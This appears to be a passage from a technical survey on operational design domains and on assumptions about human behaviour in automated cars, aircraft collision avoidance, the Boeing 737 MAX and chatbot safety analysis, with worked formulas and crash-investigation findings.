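Novelty is harder still to handle. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number. At 14,000 feet, air 30 °C warmer than standard lowers Mach 0.3 to about 0.28. (The paper's illustration goes from 0.3 to 0.225, far more than weather could cause.) A model that receives only Mach number and altitude cannot distinguish a warm day from a slower aircraft. Kaakai and colleagues explain that monitoring the inputs may not help, because engineers who knew how to detect the difference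 would have made temperature a parameter. Hawkins's example of a camera facing a low sun has the same cause, a missing parameter. The main defence is to compile the list of parameters carefully before training, though an output outside its expected range may sometimes reveal the problem.

A simpler mistake can arise with heavy cargo aircraft, which often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the domain in actual use would extend to about Mach 0.5. Either the makers meant to exclude these aircraft or they missed a requirement, and they may not discover a missed requirement until the system is in service. Kaakai and colleagues want engineers to analyse such outliers and revise the domain where necessary. In 2023 aviation had no established process for verifying that data cover a domain.

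### Deriving the domain from data

The 2023 method still relies on experts to write down the ranges. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (2026) instead derive the shape of the domain from recorded conditions, although people still choose which variables to record. They posted the method in January 2026 and have since revised it.

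Separate ranges for speed and altitude can include combinations that an aircraft cannot safely fly. Suppose an airliner's recorder has logged five conditions: Mach 0.3 at 5,000 feet, 0.4 at 12,000, 0.5 at 19,000, 0.6 at 26,000 and 0.7 at 33,000. The separate ranges for these data are Mach 0.3 to 0.7 and 5,000 to 33,000 feet. They include Mach 0.7 at 5,000 feet, which is too fast for a typical airliner in such dense air, and Mach 0.3 at 33,000 feet, where the air is too thin to hold the airliner up at that speed. Of the 25 possible combinations of these five speeds and five altitudes, 20 never occur in the data.

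An expert who knows how speed depends on altitude can write limits that vary together, as a flight envelope does. The German method is for cases where nobody knows the dependence well enough to write it down. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point, surrounded by a kernel, a function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. In its simplest form, with *d* for the distance to anchor *i* and *w* for the kernel's width, the local score is

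αᵢ = exp(−*d*² / 2*w*²)

The affinity score combines the local scores of all *N* anchors:

α = 1 − (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − α_N)

A condition is inside the domain if its affinity reaches a chosen threshold. For the five recorded conditions, one step of distance is Mach 0.1 or 7,000 feet, and every kernel has a width of one step.

| Condition | Inside both separate ranges | Affinity |
|---|---|---|
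| Mach 0.55 at 22,500 feet | Yes | 0.96 |
| Mach 0.6 at 19,000 feet | Yes | 0.87 |
| Mach 0.7 at 5,000 feet | Yes | 0.03 |
| Mach 0.3 at 33,000 feet | Yes | 0.03 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the domain includes the gaps between neighbouring records and excludes both dangerous corners.

The full method sets the widths automatically. It takes the typical gap between neighbouring anchors as the unit of length and gives isolated anchors narrower kernels, so that a single odd record does not claim much territory. It also merges near-identical records first, because repeats would otherwise distort the widths. In one test, duplicates cut the overlap with the correct region to 0.685, and merging restored it to 0.936. (Overlap here is the area that two regions share, divided by the area that they cover together.)

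To set the threshold, engineers hold back some valid records and decide what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. With 99 held-back records and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A future record from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling below it. This guarantee limits unnecessary exits, but not the more dangerous error of admitting a condition that belongs outside the domain.

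Known-unsafe samples help reduce that error. Engineers set a maximum affinity for them, below the threshold. If an unsafe sample's affinity is too high, the software shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats this until every unsafe sample is under the maximum. Christensen and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends. It can also exclude nearby valid conditions. Across 72 synthetic configurations, it excluded up to 5% of the valid test points that had been inside the domain.

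### How well the derived domains matched known ones

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on invented regions with known boundaries. They mainly compared it with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data. With 1,000 anchors and a threshold of 0.5, the derived domain for two separate discs had an overlap of 0.855 with the true region, against 0.488 for the hull, which fills the space between the discs. For a banana-shaped region, the figures were 0.775 and 0.338. On a ring, the hull scored marginally better, 0.898 to 0.892, though its errors lay further inside the forbidden hole. Standard statistical methods often separated inside from outside points slightly better than the new method did. The new method's advantages are that it gives the same result whatever the order of the data and can take account of unsafe samples.

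More variables made the task much harder. In a five-variable test, the fixed threshold of 0.5 admitted 86% of the points that belonged outside the region. Thresholds calibrated on held-back data admitted at most 6.4% of outside points in tests that included the five-variable region. The score therefore has no fixed meaning, and 0.5 is not a natural midpoint between safe and unsafe.

The aviation test used data for two experimental collision-avoidance systems, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that advises turns. The researchers could check their results against the systems' known domains.

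| Result | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Threshold for 10% false exclusion | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Share of admitted test points that were truly inside | Above 99% | Above 99% |
| Share of truly inside test points that the method admitted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method was almost always right when it admitted a condition, but it rejected around half of the valid ones. This is consistent with the 10% limit, because that limit applies to conditions that resemble the records, and many of the test points came from parts of the known domain that the records did not cover. A monitor built on this domain would raise many unnecessary alarms if the aircraft began to fly in new ways, although some caution is reasonable where nobody has data on how the system behaves.

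In a further test, the researchers forbade a dangerous region, defined as less than 300 feet of vertical separation with at most eight seconds to the closest approach. A convex hull admitted 54.7% of new points from this region. The kernel method admitted 4.2% when given no unsafe samples and 0.55% when given some.

Those results depend on correct labels. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived domain shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If pilots often flew in a risky way and nobody marked those records as unsafe, the domain would include the risky conditions. The researchers have not tested the method on mislabelled samples or on service conditions that differ from those in development. They offer the derived domain as one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside expert judgement.

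### The domain that a network has in effect learned

Even a complete list of conditions describes the world in terms that people chose. Ryan and McDermid object that a neural network works on arrays of numbers and may divide them up differently. A colour camera with a million pixels supplies three million numbers per picture, whereas the written domain for the runway finder has four rows. Most written domains include fog and rain because they make it hard for people to see, but a network may fail on pictures for reasons unrelated to either.

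Ryan and McDermid give the example of an image-recognition network that labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an automated test car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost track of her path. They argue that a tighter written domain, more test cases or more training data would at best "plug a few more holes", and might create false confidence. The two cases show that networks make mistakes a person would be unlikely to make, but not how often the written and learned domains differ or how much of the risk comes from the difference.

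Adding temperature to the take-off domain fixes the problem of novelty data, because engineers can name and measure temperature. But a network might depend on some combination of texture and contrast that nobody has a word for. EASA recognises part of this difficulty when it says that some parameters, especially in computer vision, need to be defined in terms of meaning. Deriving the domain from data does not remove the difficulty, because the anchors show which conditions people recorded, and a network can still give wrong answers among them.

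Ryan and McDermid propose keeping the human-written domain as the starting point for design, then examining the trained model to find out where it works. Engineers would compare the two domains for gaps and check whether another part of the system can make each gap harmless. They would retrain the model only if a gap was severe and they had no better remedy. The findings would also help them build monitors that watch for the network's own weak points instead of conditions that people find difficult.

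Engineers would have to translate what they find inside the model into real-world terms before using it in a safety analysis. Each retraining could also change the learned domain while the written one stayed the same, so they might have to repeat part of the work after every update. Ryan and McDermid say they are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be".

Collision avoidance is an easier case than finding runways in camera images. A collision avoidance system works from a few numbers, such as relative altitude and time to the closest approach, so the written domain and the network use much the same variables. The network is also a compressed copy of a large table of correct advice, so engineers can check its answers against the table. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design, called a safety net, that saves memory while keeping the advice correct even where the network alone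 would lose information. Engineers have no such table for a runway-finding network, because nobody can list every possible image with its correct answer.

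## What designers assume drivers, road users and pilots will do

Engineers who argue that a car or an aircraft is safe already set numerical limits for human behaviour, such as how hard the driver ahead might brake, how fast a pedestrian might cross, or how many seconds a pilot might take to respond to a warning. Each limit is a behavioural assumption, and the safety claim depends on people staying within it. Investigators have compared several of these assumptions with what drivers and pilots did, and often found differences.

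### The distance to the car ahead

No car can protect itself against everything other drivers might do, since a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot escape if they steer into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses this example to argue that a safety guarantee has to rest on reasonable limits to other people's behaviour. The paper comes from Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, and calls its model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS gives a mathematical form to the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

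The simplest RSS rule is for a car following another along a single lane. The gap is safe if the rear car can stop without a collision even when the front car brakes as hard as the model allows, the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, and it then brakes only as hard as its maker guarantees. The minimum gap *d* is

*d* = *v*(rear) × *ρ* + ½ × *a* × *ρ*² + (*v*(rear) + *a* × *ρ*)² / (2 × *b*(rear)) − *v*(front)² / (2 × *b*(front))

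or zero if the result is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *v*(rear), *v*(front) | Speeds of the two cars | 30 m/s each (108 km/h) |
| *ρ* | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| *b*(rear) | Weakest braking of the rear car after that | 4 m/s² |
| *b*(front) | Hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

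The first two terms add up to 15.25 m, the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance from 31 m/s, about 120.1 m. The last term, 56.25 m, is the distance the front car covers while it stops, and it is subtracted because it gives the rear car more room. The gap is 79.1 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car stays within the braking limit and does not reverse. The gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, because after their speeds become equal, the front car is always slower. So if the gap becomes unsafe and the rear car responds as required, the rear car either regains a safe gap or stops before hitting the front car.

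Three of the limits concern the rear car. Its manufacturer can measure the response time and cap the acceleration in software, and an ODD that excludes ice helps keep the braking figure accurate. *b*(front) is an assumption about an unknown driver in a vehicle whose brakes the rear car cannot check. The table shows how much depends on this assumption. The last column assumes that every car is 4.5 m long and keeps the minimum gap.

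| Hardest braking assumed ahead | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 60.4 m | 1,660 |
| 8 m/s² | 79.1 m | 1,290 |
| 10 m/s² | 90.4 m | 1,140 |
| No limit | 135.4 m | 770 |

Lowering the assumed maximum braking of the car in front from 8 to 6 m/s² shortens the gap by about 19 m and lets the lane carry nearly 30% more cars. If the driver in front brakes at 8 m/s² after all, perhaps because a child has run into the road, then in the worst case that the other limits permit, the rear car hits the stopped front car at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. The people in both cars bear that risk, and those in front had no say in the figure. Those in front might also get the blame, since the rear car kept the required gap and responded properly. Most of the benefit goes to other traffic and to the company whose cars complete their trips sooner.

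The rear car could avoid the crash by braking at 4.8 m/s² instead of its guaranteed minimum of 4 m/s². But a manufacturer that counts on this has in effect replaced the guaranteed figure with a more optimistic one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. A higher limit covers more of what drivers really do, but it makes cars more hesitant. Without a limit, a car would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were stationary. Germany has chosen a cautious value. Its rules let developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², according to an overview by the engineering association IEEE (2022).

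### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

IEEE's standard 2846 extends this approach to other road users. It sets out the minimum assumptions that developers must consider when they model how these users move. Behaviour is "reasonably foreseeable" under the standard if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

The assumptions vary with the scenario. When a car follows another, developers need only assume a limit on how hard the one in front might brake. If there is also a vehicle behind, they must add limits on how hard its driver might accelerate, how weakly the driver might brake and how long the driver might take to respond. For people on a crossing, the assumptions cover speed, changes of direction and response time. Developers must also allow for some rule-breaking, such as pedestrians who cross against the signal and drivers who ignore a right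 of way.

IEEE's overview gives all these limits as symbols, without values. A companion document, IEEE (2024), offers ways to choose values that fit a scenario, update them as it develops and validate the choice. The definition itself has no threshold for how rare an action must be before designers may ignore it. Somebody still has to set one, because in a large enough fleet almost any behaviour, including reversing on a motorway, has a measurable rate.

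Measurements do not settle what pedestrian speed to assume either. The working group reviewed 30 documents on how road users move. One reports an average walking speed of 1.5 m/s at a crossing without signals. Another gives an average of 1.8 m/s and a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers. The highest running speed in the documents is 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinter in history. The European limit of 5 km/h for pedestrians is 1.4 m/s, which is below both averages, and many ordinary pedestrians walk faster than that.

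The following example shows why a regulator might still choose such a figure. A pedestrian is standing 3 m from the path of a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². The car must be able to stop before the pedestrian reaches its path.

| Assumed speed of the pedestrian | Time to cover 3 m | Highest safe speed for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s | 2.2 s | 48 km/h |
| 1.8 m/s | 1.7 s | 34 km/h |
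| 4.6 m/s | 0.65 s | 4 km/h |
| 12.4 m/s | 0.24 s | None |

If designers assumed that anyone on the pavement might step out as quickly as the fastest jaywalker, the car would have to crawl past everyone. They can narrow this assumption by using what the car detects, such as a person facing away from the road, but they then need evidence that people facing away seldom step out.

### Drivers who stop watching

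In a partly automated car, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over, so the safety argument depends on the driver's attention. For this reason, developers who follow ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction, analyse foreseeable misuse. *New definition and specification of Operational Design Condition for autonomous railway system* (Louhichi and Sassi, 2023) adapts the standard's method for trains. Analysts consider what misuse could occur, who might commit it and why, how the person and the system interact, and what the operating conditions are. The answers give them specific scenarios to assess, such as a drowsy driver on an empty line at night. If the risk is too high, they change the system.

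Tesla's Autopilot, which combines steering assistance with adaptive cruise control, became the main US case on whether a manufacturer had done enough to address misuse. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the regulator's review of 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which early reports alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path, and 13 of those crashes killed 14 people.

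Investigators had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes to work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 it was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. At 30 m/s a car covers 150 m in five seconds, which on a dry road is normally enough for an alert driver to stop. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

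These drivers had nevertheless passed Tesla's engagement checks. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks with a system that operated very permissively. If a driver tried to correct the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved. Other manufacturers' systems paused and resumed automatically. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* describes the result as "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

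These figures come only from crashes, so they leave out drivers who saw a hazard and braked in time, and they do not show what share of Autopilot drivers were inattentive. NHTSA could not establish a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla learns mainly of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. But the review shows that a driver could pass Tesla's checks without watching the road, so a safety argument that treated a pass as proof of attention would be unsound.

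Tesla recalled its cars with Autopilot in December 2023 to add more controls and alerts. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, had received the remedy by January 2026. This percentage counts software updates and is little evidence of whether drivers now pay attention. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing 20 crashes after the update and its own preliminary tests (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). One part of the remedy let drivers activate Autopilot with a single pull of the lever, to reduce confusion about which mode was on, but it was optional and owners had to find the setting in a menu. NHTSA found that drivers could switch this setting on or off while the car was moving.

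Concern has since spread to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires supervision. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 over traffic violations and crashes, and in March 2026 escalated another over the system's performance in poor visibility. In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how well the safeguards work when drivers block the cabin camera or wear sunglasses or hats to defeat it. The videos suggest that this misuse has continued since the recall, but they don't show how common it is.

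### What a driver-monitoring camera measures

A camera pointed at the driver seems to solve part of this problem because it can detect where the driver is looking. Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, uses one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, examined two BlueCruise crashes that killed three people in 2024. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes a record of one driver's gaze in the five seconds before the car hit a stationary vehicle in San Antonio at almost 75 mph.

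| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver spent one second out of five looking at the road, in glances too short to recognise the hazard. Ford's software nevertheless classed the driver as attentive, because each glance at the road reset the countdown to a warning. If such a timer allowed three seconds, a driver who repeatedly looked away for 2.9 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 would watch the road about 6% of the time and never receive a warning. Software that added up the time spent looking away over the last ten or twenty seconds would catch this pattern.

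In the Philadelphia crash, the driver was impaired by alcohol, was probably using a phone and was travelling at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. NTSB found that the camera could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the line of sight. It also criticised Ford for permitting hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits, which is a matter of the ODD. It recommended that Ford detect accumulated distraction and phones in the line of sight, and called for federal rules on driver monitoring in all such cars. Shepardson of Reuters reported that Ford promised to take the recommendations seriously and noted that one of the drivers was impaired.

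Ford learned of one of these crashes from a message board and of the other from an NTSB inquiry. Its cars did not automatically report that their airbags had gone off, whereas Tesla's usually do. This helps to explain why Tesla submitted 2,439 reports to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total, while no other carmaker submitted more than 99. The reports are therefore a poor basis for comparing how drivers of different makes behave. A manufacturer that receives few reports may have no way of finding out about misuse.

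### Adding human capabilities to the domain

The San Antonio crash happened at night on an interstate while BlueCruise was running, and the weather played no part. An ODD that lists only the surroundings could count the car as inside it, even though the driver was not doing what the system required. Louhichi and Sassi recommend a broader concept for such cases, the operational design condition, which Khastgir introduced in 2020. It combines the ODD with the capabilities that the system and the person need.

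Louhichi and Sassi divide human capabilities into recognition, judgement and action. A person can fail by misunderstanding a situation, misjudging it, making a mistake, being unable to act or deliberately misusing the system. Causes include distraction, drowsiness and overconfidence. Test engineers can then combine ODD conditions with human failings, such as fog with a drowsy operator. In service, software would compare the person's current state with the requirement, as it does for rain or light.

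Here is an invented example for a car like the one in San Antonio.

| Human capability | Requirement | Source of the live value |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Eyes on the road for at least 7 of the last 10 seconds | Driver-facing camera |
| Alertness | No signs of sleep | Driver-facing camera |
| Understanding | Knows that the car may not brake for a stationary vehicle at motorway speed | None |

The camera can check the first two with some error, but no sensor can check the third. A manufacturer could train drivers, test them before the first trip or redesign the system so that drivers need to understand less about it. The manufacturer would need separate evidence that any of these measures works.

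Adding the driver to the domain also changes how the car must respond to leaving it. When rain becomes too heavy, a partly automated car can ask the driver to take over. A driver who has fallen asleep may be unable to respond, so the car needs to wake the driver or reach a minimal risk condition without help. The operational design condition identifies this requirement but does not supply the figures. Louhichi and Sassi leave a full taxonomy of human capabilities and a trial on a real railway to future work.

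### Pilots and collision warnings

Airline pilots have far more training than drivers, and regulators specify how many seconds they should take to respond to a collision warning. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes too close, gives the pilot a resolution advisory, an instruction such as to climb or descend. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, lists TCAS and the newer ACAS Xa and Xo as the only such systems currently mandatory in Europe.

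*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that, under international provisions, pilots are expected to respond to a first advisory within five seconds. TCAS calculations assume that the pilot then accelerates the aircraft vertically at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* explains that the assumed delay falls to 2.5 seconds if the advisory changes. For urgent changes, such as a reversal from climb to descent, the assumed acceleration rises to 0.35 g.

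Suppose the crew of a level aircraft gets a TCAS instruction to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, 25 seconds before the aircraft is closest to another. If the crew responds as assumed, after five seconds, the aircraft will have gained about 460 feet by the closest point. If the crew takes ten seconds, it will have gained about 335 feet, so the extra five seconds lose more than a quarter of the added separation. A crew that descends instead makes the danger worse.

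Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar recordings from core European airspace to check how pilots respond to advisories. They analysed 1,176 advisories that lasted more than eight seconds, long enough for a pilot to react. At the first check, pilots had followed only 38% of them, and had not followed or had flown in the opposite direction to 58%. Twelve seconds after the advisory, the results were much better, but pilots were still not responding correctly to almost a third, and the share of excessive reactions had doubled.

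Radar gives an incomplete picture of what happens in the cockpit, and the results depend on the criteria used to judge pilots' responses. Michalski and Drozdowski applied one method based on industry guidance and a less strict one for cases where pilots had to change their vertical speed a great deal. Even so, they conclude that pilots often do not fly advisories correctly. They also found aircraft operating daily with TCAS out of service, or in a mode that gives warnings without instructions. The assumption about the pilot's response does not apply to those aircraft because there is no advisory to follow.

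A single compliance rate can also mislead. Suppose pilots follow 80% of advisories overall, but only 50% in the most dangerous tenth of encounters, when they are busiest. A designer who used the average would expect pilots to ignore 20% of advisories in those encounters, when they actually ignore 50%. In simulated encounters, models that applied the average everywhere have produced lower estimates of collision risk than models in which compliance varied with the situation.

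Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre reduces dependence on the pilot. A validation study for the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for air traffic research, found significant safety benefits from automatic responses that began within four seconds, whatever compliance rate the analysts assumed for pilots. When the autopilot responds, engineers can establish most of the response time by testing the equipment.

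### The pilots in Boeing's safety assessment

An assumption about pilots affected the design of the Boeing 737 MAX itself. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted when a single sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the pilot corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

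The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, lists four assumptions that Boeing used to assess what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with the normal controls, and that this would not take exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the extra force on the controls, and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

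Boeing assumed such pilots when it classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A hazard's class determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. An assumption about people could therefore lower the standard the equipment had to meet.

Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but it only made the stabiliser move as MCAS would. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off the stick shaker (a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall) and made the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings disagree. Pilots in service would therefore face several problems at once, with no obvious common cause, instead of the one problem that pilots had to recognise in the simulator.

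A sensor fault of this kind preceded both fatal accidents. On 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose of Lion Air flight 610 down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered most of these inputs, but not the last few, and the crash killed 189 people. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently used the switches that cut off electrical control of the stabiliser, as the procedure required. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls. Judging by the flight data, they later switched the electrical control back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed 157 people.

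A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight with the same fault and landed safely. They noticed the repeated movements after countering several of them. The captain used the cut-off switches, turned them back on, and switched them off again when the problem returned. Pilots could therefore save the aircraft, but this crew also needed time to work out what was happening, so their success does not support an assumption of immediate action. The NTSB found that the responses differed between the three flights and that none matched Boeing's assumptions. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots.

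The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked for a reassessment of the 737 MAX and all other US-certified transport aircraft whose safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. The reassessment was to consider every alert that a fault might cause. The NTSB also asked for validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit displays that show more clearly what to do first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method was available for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

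The FAA first responded nine days after the Lion Air crash by ordering an expanded procedure in the flight manual, which told crews to cut off the electrical control and leave it off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crash came four months later. When the FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, it required changes to the aircraft as well as new simulator training for pilots. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it with the column alone. With these changes, pilots should have to intervene less often, and a slow crew has more time to do so.

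To support an assumption like Boeing's, engineers would need to put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, introduce the faulty sensor with all its alarms without warning them beforehand, and time their responses. Even if 20 out of 20 crews responded correctly, the calculation used for Waymo's closed lanes would give 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of crews would fail. The result would apply only to crews with similar training and workload.

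## A mathematical bound on what the user may do

Mobileye's rule for following another car limits one quantity, how hard the driver ahead might brake. Chatbot designers have no such quantity to limit, because users can type anything and then do what they like with the reply. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) instead proposes a limited set of user actions that can change with what the AI system knows about the user. The paper takes the ODD from control engineering and extends it to conversation. In control engineering, the analysis of aircraft collision avoidance assumes limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack.

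One of their examples is a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot suggests taking a bowl, the child may put a metal one in the microwave. Nothing in the reply is harmful in itself, so a check on the text alone would miss the danger, which lies in what the child does next. Similarly, a car accelerating towards a traffic jam has not hit anything yet but may soon be unable to stop.

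Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined. They distinguish these needs from values such as brevity and friendliness, which a system can trade against each other. Mathematically, the system maximises a quantity that represents the values, subject to constraints that require it to meet the needs at every moment.

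### The conversation as a game

The model has two players, the AI system and the human, who act in steps. The symbols here are simpler than those in the paper.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the microwave example |
|---|---|---|
| *z* | The AI's internal state, which encodes its understanding of the interaction | The child has asked how to heat some food |
| *a* | The AI's action | A reply |
| *h* | The human's action | Typing a message; putting a bowl in the microwave |
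| *F* | The failure set: states in which, as far as the AI can tell, a critical need may have been violated | A metal bowl is in the running microwave |
| *ℓ*(*z*) | The safety margin: how far *z* is from failure, with zero or less meaning failure | +1 or −1 |
| *B*(*z*) | The predictive action bound: the human actions that the analysis must guard against in state *z* | What the child might do next |

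For a chatbot, *z* could be the list of numbers into which a language model encodes the conversation so far. Human actions include things done away from the keyboard, such as buying something online. A world model *f*, which is a learned or hand-written prediction of what happens next, gives the AI's next state:

*z*′ = *f*(*z*, *a*, *h*, *o*)

where *o* is whatever the AI observes after the two actions.

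Real failures also depend on the state of the world and the human's beliefs and intentions, most of which the AI cannot observe. For example, Bajcsy and Fisac describe a chatbot that makes a racist remark and may not detect how it affects the user. They therefore define *F* in terms of the AI's state, and ask the AI to avoid states in which it would conclude that something may have gone wrong.

Somebody still has to specify what counts as failure. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest drawing on explicit rules from society's representatives, common sense extracted from a language model, and feedback from individual users. A language model may already associate metal bowls with microwave fires, but a user with a severe nut allergy has to mention it.

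### From any action to a normative subset

The predictive action bound maps each AI state *z* to a set of human actions, *B*(*z*). Actions in the set are called allowable, which means only that the system must stay safe if the human takes them. The most cautious bound includes every action a human could take, while a normative bound leaves some out. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that a designer might exclude reckless behaviour, such as taking a harmful action while aware of its consequences.

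Because the set depends on *z*, the same action can be allowable at one point in a conversation and excluded at another. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave is allowable while the child knows nothing about metal, and a normative bound could exclude it once the child has understood a warning. A fixed limit, such as a maximum walking speed for pedestrians, cannot represent this dependence on *z*.

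The analysis treats all allowable actions alike, however improbable some of them are. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of such methods in robotics, call this a robust guarantee: the system never fails, whatever happens within the bound. A probabilistic guarantee instead assigns likelihoods to what might happen and requires

P(the system never fails) ≥ 1 − *δ*

for some small *δ*. Hsu and colleagues consider this good enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, whose occasional failures may be acceptable. They are more wary of it for cars, because a rare event can be catastrophic and still hardly change the average. Scale has a similar effect on chatbots. With a *δ* of one in a million per conversation, a service that handles 100 million conversations a week could have 100 failures a week and still meet its guarantee.

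A robust guarantee requires a complete list of what people might do. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest prompting a language model with the ODD and sampling many hypothetical responses. Sampling can easily miss rare responses. If the model produces a particular dangerous response once in a thousand attempts, 500 samples will miss it about 61% of the time. They also propose training a virtual adversary, a model of the user that searches for the most damaging allowable behaviour. This should find rare dangers more efficiently, but only if the designers' rules count them as allowable.

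Engineers can also narrow the bound during use as they learn more about the person. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes methods that make a robot less cautious by adjusting its filter's ODD as the robot's uncertainty about a human changes. Hsu and colleagues warn that such methods usually lose the guarantee of safety at all times unless designers make further assumptions about the human.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to replace a socket, and the messages read like an electrician's, so the bound on the user's behaviour excludes touching a live wire. Ten minutes later, the user asks a question that shows they are a beginner and have already opened the socket with the power on. The chatbot can then widen the bound, but it may no longer have any reply that keeps the user safe. To avoid this, the analysis would have had to allow for a beginner from the start.

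### The safe set and its value

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The safe set Ω contains each starting state *z*₀ for which some AI policy keeps every later state out of *F*, whatever the unobserved facts might be and whatever allowable actions the human takes:

Ω = {*z*₀ : some AI policy exists such that, for all hidden facts consistent with *z*₀ and all allowable human policies, *z*ₜ is outside *F* at every time *t* ≥ 0}

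The order of "some" and "all" matters here. Suppose one user is allergic to nuts and another to milk, and the chatbot does not know which of them is asking for a recipe. A safe recipe exists for each user, but the chatbot needs a single policy that works for both. That policy could be to ask about allergies first and then choose a recipe based on the answer.

A state can be outside the failure set and still not be in the safe set. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. They also point out that finding some safe set is usually easy, since a robot in a static environment can avoid every collision by never moving. Designers want the largest safe set, which leaves the system the most freedom to be useful.

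To find it, Bajcsy and Fisac treat the conversation as a contest over the margin. The AI tries to keep the margin high, and the virtual adversary tries to bring it down by choosing the worst allowable human behaviour. The result is the value function:

*V*(*z*₀) = max over AI policies of [min over allowable human policies of (min over *t* ≥ 0 of *ℓ*(*z*ₜ))]

The innermost minimum is the value at the worst moment of the conversation, so harmless replies cannot compensate for a disaster. If *V* is positive, some AI policy can prevent failure even against the worst allowable behaviour, but if *V* is negative, no policy can.

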